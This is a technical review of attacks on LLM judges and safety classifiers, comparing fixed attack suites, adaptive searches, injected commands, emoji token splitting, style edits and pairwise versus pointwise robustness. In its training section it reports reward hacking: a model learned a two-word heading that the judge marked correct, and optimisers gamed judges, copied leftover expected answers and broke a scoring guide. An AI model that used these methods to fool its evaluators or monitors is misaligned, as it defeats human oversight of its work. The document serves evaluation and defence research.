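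The ranking of attacks also depends on the judges. RobustJudge's combined attack relies largely on commands, which rarely worked in the 2026 moderation test by Li, Huang and colleagues. That test used a different task and different judges, so it doesn't contradict RobustJudge. But the top attack on a 2025 list may rank near the bottom against a current judge, and a tester who keeps only that attack to save money could miss the one that works.

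### What a fixed set can show

A fixed set makes comparison easier because two judges can score the same attacked answers. The tester can then apply the McNemar test to the items on which they disagree, which takes fewer items than comparing two separate samples. The same method works for one judge before and after a change, such as a model update or a new template. Other researchers can repeat the test if the tester publishes the attacked answers along with the recipes. Publishing the answers matters most for the search methods, because a second run of PAIR will produce different text.

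A fixed set of attacks is also good at finding failures that are easy to exploit. The handwritten attacks require no access to the judge's weights, no queries to it and no skill, so any student or company with a stake in the verdict could use them. A judge that fails against them isn't ready to judge submissions from people who want to win, and the operator can learn this with a few thousand calls. The operator doesn't need to spend money on searching for stronger attacks until the judge passes.

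Passing means much less. Maloyan's thesis states the reason formally. It treats a judge as a rule h that turns text into a decision, and defines its robustness R(h) as the expected probability that small changes to the text leave the decision the same. V(h) is the judge's vulnerability to a given family of attacks, and the attack success rate estimates it. For attacks that make only small changes, the thesis proves that

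V(h) ≤ 1 − R(h)

or, rearranged, R(h) ≤ 1 − V(h). If the suite succeeds on 5% of items, the judge's robustness is at most about 95%, and nothing in the formula stops it from being 40%. The success rate puts a ceiling on robustness but no floor under it. Even the ceiling applies only to small changes, so it doesn't cover attacks that rewrite or replace the whole answer, as several of RobustJudge's do.

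Testing an attack on more items doesn't show how well the judge resists other attacks. If an attack failed on all 2,088 items, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from zero to 0.18%. That would be strong evidence that the judge resists this attack on similar items, but it would give no information about an attack with different wording. To learn about other attacks, the tester has to add attacks that work in other ways.

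RobustJudge's 15 attacks don't cover some known weaknesses. For example, none of them splits words with emojis, which changes the tokens that the judge reads. In the Emoji Attack study, splitting words this way lowered the rate at which ten judges recognised harmful replies by 12% on average. For one of those judges, ShieldLM, the rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% on replies to one type of jailbreak. An operator using ShieldLM could get a good result on RobustJudge without learning about this weakness.

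Attackers can also extend a list faster than testers can. Zhao and colleagues started with ten short replies that fool judges, searched 1.5 million sentences for similar ones, and found new replies that also worked. Al Masoud and colleagues conclude that blocking a list of known strings can't solve the problem. Testing with such a list has the same weakness, especially once the list is public, because a developer can then train a judge to resist the listed strings without making it any better at grading. Keeping some attacks unpublished, or writing new ones of each type for each round of testing, gives some protection.

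A suite may also underestimate the danger because its attacks don't suit the judge's set-up. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar framework, RobustMLLMJudge, for general-purpose models that judge images as well as text. Existing attacks inflated these judges' scores, but constraints in how the judges evaluate submissions limited the attacks. The researchers then designed an attack around those constraints. It makes the judge more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about the content, and it moves the judge's internal representation of the submission closer to those of high-scoring ones. This attack was more effective and transferred better than the existing ones, so testing with only the older attacks would have made the judges look more robust than they were.

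Li, Xu and colleagues also found that a commercial judge from Alibaba resisted the conventional attacks but not a composite one. A report on a fixed suite should therefore claim only that this judge, with this template, resisted these 15 attacks at these budgets. It should list the rate for each attack and task, the version of the suite, and the model on which each transferred text was optimised.

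## Testing against an attacker who adapts

A fixed set of attacks tests a judge on texts written in advance. An attacker can also see how the judge responds, revise the text and try again. An adaptive test measures what such an attacker could achieve, and its result can differ greatly from that of a fixed set. On one safety classifier, four fixed wrappers together flipped 3.4% of correct verdicts, but Gao's search for text using the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30.

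### What the attacker knows and when the search stops

The result of an adaptive test means little unless the tester states what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get and what makes the search stop. Li, Xu and colleagues cover part of this in RobustJudge by defining each attack method with a setting F for the feedback it receives and a setting B for its budget. Their formula also includes the reference answer as an input, although they assume that a content author can't see the rival answer. Anyone who copies the set-up should state whether the attack uses the reference answer.

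| What the attacker can use | How it helps a search |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | They show whether an attempt worked, but not how close a failed attempt came |
| Scores | They show which of two failed attempts did better |
| Probabilities | They reveal progress too small to change the verdict |
| Weights | They let the attacker calculate which changes of wording should help |
| The judge prompt | The attacker can fit the text to the layout, or imitate it |
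| Details of the defence | The attacker can discard texts that the defence would catch |

Suppose a classifier gives a harmful reply a 99% probability of being harmful, and a change of wording lowers this to 80%. The verdict is still "unsafe", so an attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell that the change helped and may drop it, while one who sees probabilities keeps it and builds on it.

An attacker can know the judge prompt or the defence without having the weights. For example, the null model that topped AlpacaEval 2.0 used text written to fit the benchmark's template, although its makers could only query the judge. If a judge's weights are published, anyone can download it and search for attacks on their own computer, where the operator can't limit the number of attempts or detect them.

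The test should allow as many attempts as a real attacker would have. A student may get to submit an exam once, while a company preparing for a leaderboard can often query the same judge thousands of times beforehand. At TypeSafe AI's price for its judge, 1,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about four cents.

Some searches stop at the first success, some after several rounds without improvement, and some only when the budget runs out.

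### Why one success rate is not enough

A single success rate hides the number of attempts behind it. A more useful result is a curve that gives the share of correct clean verdicts that the attacker has flipped after b attempts:

S(b) = items flipped within b attempts ÷ items with a correct clean verdict

The table shows made-up results for two judges.

| Attempts per item | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
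| 1 | 4% | 15% |
| 100 | 20% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 20% |

Judge A is the better choice for marking an exam that students submit once, and judge B for a public leaderboard that lets developers test their entries. A tester who reported only the result after 100 attempts would conclude that the judges are about equally robust.

The rate at any budget is only a minimum, since a better search might flip more verdicts with the same number of attempts.

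Two precautions keep the curve from overstating the attacker's success. A search that scores 1,000 texts and keeps the best will tend to pick one that got a lucky score, so the tester should score the final text again several times and count only successes that repeat. If the attacker searches for one text to use on many submissions, the tester should measure its success on items not used in the search. Such a text may take 100,000 queries to find, but that averages ten queries per submission if the attacker uses it on 10,000 submissions.

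### Three attacks on one safety classifier

Gao's study gives the clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on the same judge. The judge is a 13-billion-parameter classifier released with HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. It only decides whether a model's reply complied with such a request. The test set contains 596 replies, each labelled by the majority vote of three people. All the experiments ran on a single free GPU.

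The four fixed wrappers used no information from the classifier. The guided search chose among ready-made wrappers and used the classifier's probability to see which ones helped. The third attack used the classifier's weights to search for a short string to add to the reply. It considered 32 candidates at each of 50 steps, or 1,600 per reply. None of the attacks changed the harmful text itself.

| Attack | Information used | Verdicts flipped | 95% Wilson interval |
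|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four fixed wrappers | None | About 9 of 263 (3.4%) | 1.8% to 6.4% |
| Guided search over wrappers | Probabilities | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 1.2% to 29.8% |
| Search for an added string | Weights | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 52.1% to 83.3% |

Gao reports only the percentage for the fixed wrappers. The number 263 is derived from the classifier's accuracy figures, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

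The three samples differ, and the last row's 30 replies were all ones the classifier had correctly and confidently labelled as harmful. Confident verdicts should be harder to overturn than average ones, so this choice of sample probably made the search using weights look weaker than it is. If both searches were equally effective on the same kind of reply, a difference as large as 1 of 15 versus 21 of 30 would occur by chance about once in 13,000 tests.

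It is much less clear whether guidance helped the wrapper search at all. With a sample of only 15, the search's interval runs from about 1% to 30%, so the search may have done no better than the fixed wrappers or several times better.

Access to the weights may explain only part of the difference. The search that used the weights had better information, but it also had a far wider choice of texts, because it could build new strings token by token while the guided search could only pick from a library of ready-made wrappers. To separate the two effects, a tester could build strings token by token using only the classifier's probabilities. If that also flipped most verdicts, keeping the weights secret would give little protection. Gao lists an attacker who needs no weights as future work.

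The average number of steps per flip depends on whether the tester counts failed searches. Gao reports an average of 21.4, which leaves out the nine replies on which the search used all 50 steps and failed. Including them, the search took about 900 steps for 21 flips, or 43 steps per flip. An attacker doesn't know in advance on which replies the search will fail, so the higher figure is the better estimate of how many steps a flip takes.

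Gao rightly describes the 70% as a lower bound, because searches of this type usually get far larger budgets. Gao also expects that more steps would flip some of the nine remaining replies, but the evidence for this is weak. The success rate had levelled off before the 50 steps ended, and the classifier still gave the nine replies a 93% to 100% probability of being harmful. A longer string, more candidates per step or restarting the search might work better than extra steps.

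Two people checked whether a random sample of 80 flipped replies were still harmful. They agreed on 75, and after a review of the other five, all 80 counted as harmful. In two of those five, an opening refusal had misled one of the checkers. Such refusals also misled the LLM judges in the same study.

Against the fixed wrappers alone, the classifier looks far more robust than the three general-purpose models, on which at least one wrapper flipped most of the correct verdicts. Gao therefore recommends a dedicated classifier but warns that an attacker can search an open one directly for inputs that fool it. The advice makes sense when nobody is likely to run such a search. The study doesn't show which judge would hold up better if someone did, because Gao ran the weight-based search only on the classifier.

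### When a search adds little

In other tests, adaptive search helped the attacker much less. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compared an adaptive search with three fixed injections on five judges. The simplest injection is a plain instruction to give a high score. Another puts a list of long, rare words before the instruction, and the third, contextual misdirection, surrounds the instruction with text that seems to belong to the evaluation.

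The adaptive search is a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful texts in each generation to produce the next. It starts with 50 texts, a tenth of them based on attacks known to work. It stops when it reaches the target score, after five generations without improvement, or after 20 generations in total, so it can test up to about 1,000 texts.

| Judge | Plain instruction | Best of the three fixed injections | Adaptive search |
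|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The search beat the best fixed injection by about 4 to 6 percentage points on four judges. On Llama-3.2-3B, it did slightly worse than the plain instruction, although Maloyan and Namiot write that it had the highest success rate on every model. In their survey, Al Masoud and colleagues name contextual misdirection as the best attack on Gemma-3-27B, but the search did better in the original paper's table.

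The five rates for the search above probably mix two kinds of attacker. They average 58.6%, which lies between the search's success rates for the two kinds in a separate table. The search succeeded 53.2% of the time for content authors, who control only the submission, and 68.5% for insiders, who can alter the judge's instructions. The fixed injections succeeded 35.7% to 48.6% of the time for content authors. For these attackers, who are the usual case, the best estimate of what the search adds is therefore 4.6 points (53.2% minus 48.6%).

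A gain that small could be due to chance. With the stated 200 trials per judge, the difference between 67.7% and 72.3% is about one standard error if the trials are independent. The researchers used a paired test, which can detect smaller differences, and report that the search was significantly better. But their figures don't quite fit the stated sample size. Any share of 200 trials is a multiple of 0.5%, and 72.3% isn't. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for that rate, but they report 4.8.

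Their definition of success is also broad, counting any change of verdict or any change of at least two points in the score. The change doesn't have to favour the author, so some of the successes may be submissions that the judge marked down.

The gain may have been small because the fixed injections already worked on these judges about half the time, which left less for a search to add. In Gao's test, by contrast, the fixed wrappers had failed on almost every reply. A search is most informative on a judge that resists the fixed attacks.

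What the search was rewarded for may explain the result on Llama-3.2-3B. The genetic algorithm rates each text by a formula:

fitness = 0.8 × change in score + 0.2 × (1 − estimated chance of detection)

If a search's fitness function also rewards looking less suspicious, a text can gain fitness even if it moves the score less. To keep the search from doing worse than a simple attack, testers can put every fixed attack into the starting population and keep the one that moves the verdict most. They should also compare the search with the best fixed attack on each item, because an attacker who can test 1,000 texts can also test the three fixed attacks.

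### One answer on a commercial judge

Attackers often know little about a commercial judge beyond its scores. Li, Xu and colleagues tested two such services on Alibaba's cloud platform, PAI-Judge and PAI-Judge-Plus. Each scores an answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and also gives an overall score. The platform doesn't reveal the model version, the judge prompt or any defences.

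The researchers attacked one flawed answer in three stages. They began with five handwritten attacks from RobustJudge and its standard version of the PAIR search. These barely changed the scores. Next they ran a similar search designed for the platform. A small open model repeatedly revised the answer, guided by the returned scores, and had to keep the original errors. This didn't reliably raise the scores either. Finally, they appended varying amounts of repetitive, irrelevant text to the revised answer.

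In this last stage the scores moved a great deal, but in no consistent direction. On PAI-Judge, the overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 as the text got longer. PAI-Judge-Plus was more erratic:

| Length of the input, in characters | PAI-Judge-Plus score |
|---|---|
| About 610 | Average of the five qualities: nearly 9 |
| 1,005 | Overall: about 1 |
| 1,585 | Overall: about 1 |
| 2,000 | Average of the five qualities: about 8.5. Overall: about 8 |

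An author who happened to choose 1,005 characters would have received one of the worst scores available. To benefit, the author has to try several lengths and submit the one that scores best, so the attack depends on being able to query the service. An operator could make this harder by limiting the number of trial scorings or returning only a pass or fail.

Li, Xu and colleagues call the test a single-instance case study and say that only a broader evaluation could show how common the behaviour is. The test proves that a flawed answer can get a high score from these services, but it doesn't give a success rate or establish the cause. The researchers don't describe repeated scorings at the same length, so some of the variation in scores could be noise from the service itself. Scoring the same text ten times at each of a few lengths would show how much is noise. Appending the same irrelevant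 text to the original, unrevised answer would show whether the search had contributed to the score.

The failure of the handwritten attacks is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The platform may filter out suspicious text, or the model behind it may ignore commands. An attacker could keep rewording the text until it got past a filter, but would need a different kind of attack against a model that ignores commands.

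RobustJudge didn't test attackers who know the defence. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that such attackers are especially relevant to services whose defences stay the same for a long time. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knows what the filter looks for can test texts against a copy of it and send only those that pass, so the 95% no longer describes the risk. Maloyan and Namiot's search partly simulates such an attacker, since it penalises texts that would be flagged by a keyword check or a measure of unusual wording. A full test would run the search against the judge and its actual defence together.

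### Exploiting a judge without meaning to

Any process that produces many texts and keeps the ones a judge approves will also keep those it approved by mistake. A search can therefore exploit a judge even when the people running it are honest, and they may not notice.

Jailbreak research has this problem because its methods need an automatic judge to detect success. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts five common methods by how they use the judge. Best-of-N sends slightly altered versions of a request and relies on the judge to pick out a harmful reply. GCG-REINFORCE feeds the judge's assessment back into the search for a better prompt. The paper classes the other three, plain requests, GCG and PAIR, as independent of the judge. That is doubtful for PAIR, since the paper's own description of it includes feedback from a safety judge.

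Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly marks one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if its errors are independent. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect an error rate that small. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need to run the judge on about 30,000 harmless replies without a mistake.

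### Correcting a reported jailbreak rate

The correction that the researchers propose uses the judge's precision, which is the share of the replies it marks as harmful that really are:

corrected rate = reported jailbreak rate × precision

Suppose the judge gives method A a jailbreak rate of 90% and method B a rate of 50%. If its precision is 25% on replies from A and 70% on replies from B, the corrected rates are 22.5% and 35%, so B has the higher rate. This correction moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

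Correcting the reported rates for precision can change the ranking of methods only if precision differs between them. Multiplying every rate by one average precision would lower them all without changing their ranking. People therefore have to label a sample of replies from each method, and preferably for each tested model too.

Precision is measured per reply and the jailbreak rate per request, so whether the formula fits also depends on how the test counts successes. It fits if the search stops at the first reply the judge marks as harmful, because each successful request then has only one such reply. If the search continues and collects ten of them, the chance that at least one is really harmful is higher than the precision. With a precision of 25% and independent errors, that chance is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

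This is why the researchers recommend collecting several marked replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The advice works best if people read the replies, because the judge may keep making the same mistake on the same request. If it does, a method that makes enough attempts can collect ten false alarms as easily as one, so ten marked replies are little better evidence than one.

Precision accounts only for false alarms, so measuring a judge's accuracy also requires its recall, the share of harmful replies it catches. Gao's precision and recall figures let us compare what four judges would report on the same 596 replies, 45% of which people rated harmful.

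| Judge | Share it marks as harmful | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the classifier, which catches 97% of harmful replies and errs mainly through false alarms. It does nothing useful for the Qwen models, which miss most of the harm. Dividing by recall as well would bring all four rows to about 45%:

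estimated true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

That result is guaranteed here because the precision and recall come from the same replies. On new replies, the estimate depends on both staying the same. When recall is as low as Qwen2.5-3B's 6%, a small error in recall causes a large error in the estimate, so another judge would be a better choice. Gao didn't tune the prompt for these models, and its wording may explain part of their low recall.

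### Why the judges looked no better than a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. In Gao's test, the same classifier was right 90% of the time.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies. Another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked all of them as harmful, usually wrongly. For the accuracy test, the researchers selected 2,746 of these replies, half harmful and half harmless. Every harmless reply in the test was therefore one that StrongREJECT had misclassified, which excluded the easy cases.

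A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how many of the replies it labels are difficult. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which 9,500 are plain refusals that a judge always labels correctly and 500 are difficult replies that it labels correctly 55% of the time. Its accuracy is 97.8% on all the replies and 55% on the difficult ones. Only the first number describes its performance on ordinary output. Gao's 90% may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because HarmBench's developers built the test set to validate it.

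The lower figure still matters to a researcher who wants a second judge to confirm what the first marked as harmful, because it suggests the second judge would add little.

The researchers also tracked several attacks over the course of their searches. Human ratings of harm stayed about level, and the researchers suggest that the methods may be optimising against quirks of the judge. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, as they should if the searches were exploiting those quirks. The level ratings are also weaker evidence because the researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had marked. As they acknowledge, refusals were therefore already scarce at the start, which left less room for harm to increase.

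### Training as a search

When a judge supplies the reward, training is an adaptive search that can query the judge a very large number of times. Such a search needs little information from each query. In the failed training run by Zhao and colleagues, the model learned to announce a solution and then stop, using only yes-or-no verdicts. It gave four answers to each of 30,000 questions, so it received up to 120,000 verdicts. Gao's search using weights considered 1,600 candidates per reply.

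The exploit the model settled on hardly varied. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same two-word heading, and twelve similar openings accounted for nearly all the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct, so the model would have looked excellent to anyone who followed only the judge's verdicts.

Other measurements revealed the problem. As the answers got shorter, the model's output also diverged sharply from that of the starting model. People who train with an LLM judge can monitor both length and divergence without using the judge, though an exploit that produced long, varied answers would be harder to detect this way.

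An optimiser can also exploit a judge while the answers still look respectable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviewed legal and commercial documents and explained each problem it found. An LLM judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser, another model, repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions to raise its pass rate. The judge favoured certain standard terms, and the optimiser exploited this by telling the system to open every explanation with a set paragraph full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding problems.

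The case illustrates the mechanism convincingly, but the numbers are weak. Each rate comes from a single run, most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi couldn't release the system. The two rates also can't come from the same number of cases, because only a set of 65 could give both percentages and none of the suites was that size. A fair comparison would need the counts behind both rates and the system's precision before and after the change.

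Wahi's runs also show that a search may exploit a flaw in the test set-up instead of a weakness in the judge. In another experiment, the optimiser was supposed to improve a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, but it replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program silently entered a 3 each time. Those 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, which lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program selected the broken version. Recording a reply without a rating as a failure would have prevented this.

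A planted trap can catch exploits that nobody thought of. In some of Wahi's early runs, the document reviewers could open files left over from previous tests and copied the expected answers from them. They passed all 47 cases in one suite, compared with 68.1% without the files. One case was faulty, which reviewers could pass only by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest review would have done that, so the perfect score exposed the copying. Wahi now adds impossible cases to test suites on purpose.

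## Choosing between scoring one answer and comparing two

An operator who wants to rank answers can have the judge score each one separately (pointwise) or compare them in pairs (pairwise). Researchers disagree about which format is easier to manipulate. Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that scoring was much easier to manipulate than comparison. RobustJudge had similar results, with its combined attack succeeding 94.55% of the time in pointwise judging and 51.06% in pairwise judging. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found the opposite in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). When they made an answer sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of preferences based on scores.

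### Learned phrases

Raina and colleagues used two collections of machine-written text that people had already rated. SummEval has 100 passages with 16 summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The researchers searched for short phrases using a fifth of each collection and tested them on the rest. They added a phrase to one candidate at a time, left the others unchanged, and recorded where the judge then ranked it. In the scoring format, they ranked candidates by the judge's scores of 1 to 5. In the comparison format, the judge compared every pair in both orders, and they ranked candidates by average probability of winning.

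The phrase is added to each candidate in turn, so a phrase with no effect gives an average rank of 8.5 out of 16 for summaries and 3.5 out of 6 for replies. A phrase that always puts its candidate first gives an average rank of 1. The table shows the results for four-word phrases when the judge, FlanT5-3B, assessed overall quality.

| Text and format | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Average rank with the phrase |
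|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, scoring | 3.73 points | 4.74 points | 1.03 of 16 |
| Summaries, comparison | 50% chance of winning | 51.3% | 7.96 of 16 |
| Replies, scoring | 2.93 points | 4.63 points | 1.07 of 6 |
| Replies, comparison | 50% chance of winning | 53.9% | 3.16 of 6 |

Scoring was far easier to attack than comparison even for replies, where this model was about equally accurate in both formats (Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.36 and 0.39). Lower accuracy when scoring is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. It may have contributed for summaries, where the correlation was only 0.25 for scores, compared with 0.55 for comparisons.

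Ranks make some of the scoring results look more dramatic than they are. When the judge assessed whether summaries were consistent with the passage, the phrase raised the average score from 3.88 to 4.35, both of which round to 4. This improved the average rank from 8.5 to 1.71 because the clean scores were close together and the researchers kept the decimals.

The two formats also faced different phrases, since the researchers ran a separate search for each. The experiment therefore shows how well this search works against each format. It hardly worked against comparisons, and its two-word phrase for summaries even worsened their average rank to 9.75. JudgeDeceiver, which uses a better search, won most of its comparisons in both orders.

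### Does swapping the order protect the judge?

Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the resistance of comparisons to the attack's competing goals. The same phrase has to make the judge answer "A" when the attacked text comes first and "B" when it comes second, and doing both may be hard.

Raina and colleagues tested this idea and found little support for it. They removed the conflict by keeping the attacked summary in the same position every time, and searched for new phrases. The best average rank they reported was 6.17 with the summary always first and 7.06 with it always second. The original phrases, which had to work in both positions, had reached 6.97. Removing the conflict therefore helped the attacker slightly at most, and the ranks stayed far from the 1.03 that a phrase achieved against scoring.

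Their other explanation is that, in a comparison, a phrase has to make the judge prefer an answer over whatever text appears next to it, while a phrase aimed at scores only has to exploit one weakness in how the judge assigns high marks. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The same experiment shows why swapping the order is still necessary. Without any phrase, a summary had a 41.5% chance of winning in first position and a 58.5% chance in second. Moving it from first to second raised that chance by 17 percentage points, about twice the gain from the best phrase in this experiment.

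### Changes of style

Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers that six models had written to MT-Bench questions and recorded which answer each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of three styles, with instructions not to change or correct any facts. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. They did not search for weaknesses in a particular judge.

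Four open models served as judges. For comparisons, each judge saw the pair of answers in both orders and could choose A, B or a tie, and the researchers combined the probabilities from the two runs. For scores, each judge rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a second experiment, the researchers prepared 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required keyword or a set number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then restyled them without breaking any. The judges had to consider only the formatting rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

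| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, comparisons | Ties on matched answers, scores | Ties on matched answers, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The flip rates are averages over the three styles, but the pattern held within each style too, with every judge flipping at most 12% of its score-based preferences and at least 25% of its pairwise ones.

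Not every flip is a mistake. There is no verifiably correct verdict on MT-Bench answers, and the researchers say they measured changes in preference, not accuracy. A rewrite by o3-mini may improve a clumsy answer from an early model such as LLaMA-13B. The researchers also did not test a neutral rewrite, so some flips may come from rewriting in general rather than from assertiveness or flattery.

The matched answers avoid most of these problems, but one published example is not well matched. Its prompt forbids the words "yes" and "no", and the assertive version uses "no" twice. If the rule is read literally, the original should win rather than tie. Rerunning the rule checks on the restyled answers would show how common this is.

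A judge can also achieve a high tie rate simply by giving every answer a 7. A third experiment addresses this by comparing answers that followed all three rules with answers that broke one, two or three. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the worse one broke several rules. When the worse answer was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if it broke one or two rules, but the accuracy of scores hardly changed. This is the best evidence for scoring in the paper, because each pair had a known better answer, which the judge had to identify in both formats.

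The last experiment is less convincing. The researchers ranked the six models, made the bottom three models' answers more assertive, and ranked all six again. Those models climbed further when the ranking came from comparisons than when it came from scores. But the bottom three in the score-based ranking included GPT-4, which most people would consider the strongest of the six. A ranking that starts with GPT-4 near the bottom is of little use even if it resists manipulation. The bottom three also differed between the two formats, so the attack changed different models' answers in each.

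### How one judge can produce both results

Part of the dispute comes from studies defining success differently. Suppose a judge estimates each answer's quality in decimals and rounds to whole points when it has to give a score. An attack raises its estimate for a poor answer by two points, and a change of style raises its estimate for another answer by 0.2.

| | Poor answer against a good one | Two nearly equal answers |
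|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the attack | 5 | 7.1 |
| Estimate after the attack | 7 | 7.3 |
| Estimate for the rival | 8 | 7.2 |
| Does the reported score rise? | Yes, from 5 to 7 | No, it stays at 7 |
| Do the scores change order? | No | No, both answers get 7 |
| Does a forced choice change? | No | Yes |

In the first case, scoring looks vulnerable and comparison looks safe. The opposite appears true in the second, even though the judge and its estimates work the same way in both.

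RobustJudge's test resembles the first case. A pointwise attack succeeds if the score rises by any amount beyond what the change in content explains, while a pairwise attack succeeds only if the judge does not choose the reference over a deliberately poor answer. The pairwise criterion is much harder to meet, so the gap between 94.55% and 51.06% is weak evidence of a difference between the formats themselves.

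The test by Tripathi and colleagues is closer to the second case. They check whether the order of two answers reverses, and a score can rise a lot without reversing it. Ties also hide small changes. They calculated each score as an average of the marks from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability of each mark, and two such averages would almost never be identical. Tie rates of 85% to 93% therefore suggest that the researchers rounded the scores before comparing them.

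Rounding scores can hide many flips. Suppose an answer trails its rival by 0.2 points and a new style adds 0.5, which puts it 0.3 points ahead. A judge that always chooses the answer with the higher estimate will flip every time. When scores are rounded, the restyled answer will get the higher score only if a rounding boundary falls within those 0.3 points, which happens in about 30% of cases. The observed flip rate is 9% for scores, about a quarter of the 35% for comparisons, so rounding could account for a gap of this size, though this doesn't prove that it did. Recounting the flips with unrounded scores would help to test this.

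Raina and colleagues applied the same measure, average rank, to both formats, so different definitions of success can't explain their result. Rounding would have hidden much of the effect on consistency scores, but not the rise of a full point or more in overall quality scores. Some of the disagreement must therefore have another cause.

### Commands and style

Which format resists manipulation better may depend on the type of attack. A command to award full marks can work when the judge scores a single answer, but the judge may be less likely to follow it when a better answer appears alongside. A confident style could sway the judge more in a comparison, because the difference in confidence may be apparent only when the judge sees both answers.

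This explanation fits the results of RobustJudge, whose combined attack relies on commands, but not those of Raina and colleagues, whose phrases for scoring contain no commands and are mostly superlatives. Raina and colleagues also optimised their phrases, while the other study used the same style changes for every judge, and this difference may matter more.

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) show in *Turning Bias into Bugs* that stylistic edits can inflate scores considerably when the attacker adapts to the judge. Their attack, BITE, chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as adding formatting, emojis or padding. For each kind, it estimates how much the edit would probably raise the answer's score and adds a bonus if it has rarely tried that kind. It applies the edit with the highest total, records how the score changes, and repeats this 25 times.

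In a test on machine-learning papers written by AI models, the average score from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.67 to 7.63 after many rounds of "style" edits, and the average from Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 5.28 to 7.44. The average from OpenAI's o3-mini rose much less, from 7.43 to 7.67. A control that only rewrote the text for fluency and clarity, also over many rounds, produced about 60% of the rise on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, so some of the inflation may reflect better writing or a lucky score among many attempts. Some of the edits also changed more than style, since one added an invented citation and another claimed that earlier evaluators had approved of the answer.

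Yang and colleagues ran the attack in both formats, but their results don't show which is safer. On Qwen3-235B, the attack raised scores by an average of 2.69 points and comparison results by an average of 1.42. Scores run from 1 to 9, so 2.69 points is 34% of the range. Comparison results run from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) on one benchmark and from −2 to +2 on another, so 1.42 is 71% of the first range and 36% of the second.

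These results also don't settle whether style is more effective than commands. Averaged over both formats, BITE's style changes produced a larger gain than any injected instruction on all five judges, but BITE had 25 attempts per answer and each instruction had one.

### Combining two orders

A tester who shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders has to decide what to do when the verdicts disagree. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling such a pair a tie or sending it to a person. Other studies average the two results or combine the probabilities behind them.

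The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of equally good answers, attacks one answer in each pair, and shows the judge each pair in both orders. The judge picks whichever answer comes first on 60 pairs, the attacked answer both times on 25, and the other answer both times on 15.

| Rule | Result for the attacked answer |
|---|---|
| Average the verdicts | It wins 55% of comparisons |
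| Call a split verdict a tie | 25 wins, 60 ties, 15 losses |
| Combine the probabilities | Between 25 and 85 wins |
| Count only wins in both orders | 25 wins |

The third rule gives such a wide range because small differences decide the 60 split pairs. If the judge gives answer X a 70% chance when X comes first, and answer Y a 60% chance when Y comes first, the totals are 1.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. X wins, even though the judge chose the first answer both times.

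Tripathi and colleagues combined probabilities, which may partly explain their tie rates of 2% to 7%. Counting split verdicts as ties would have raised the rate, perhaps by a lot. But it would not have removed a real preference for assertive answers, because a judge with that preference chooses the assertive answer whichever position it appears in.

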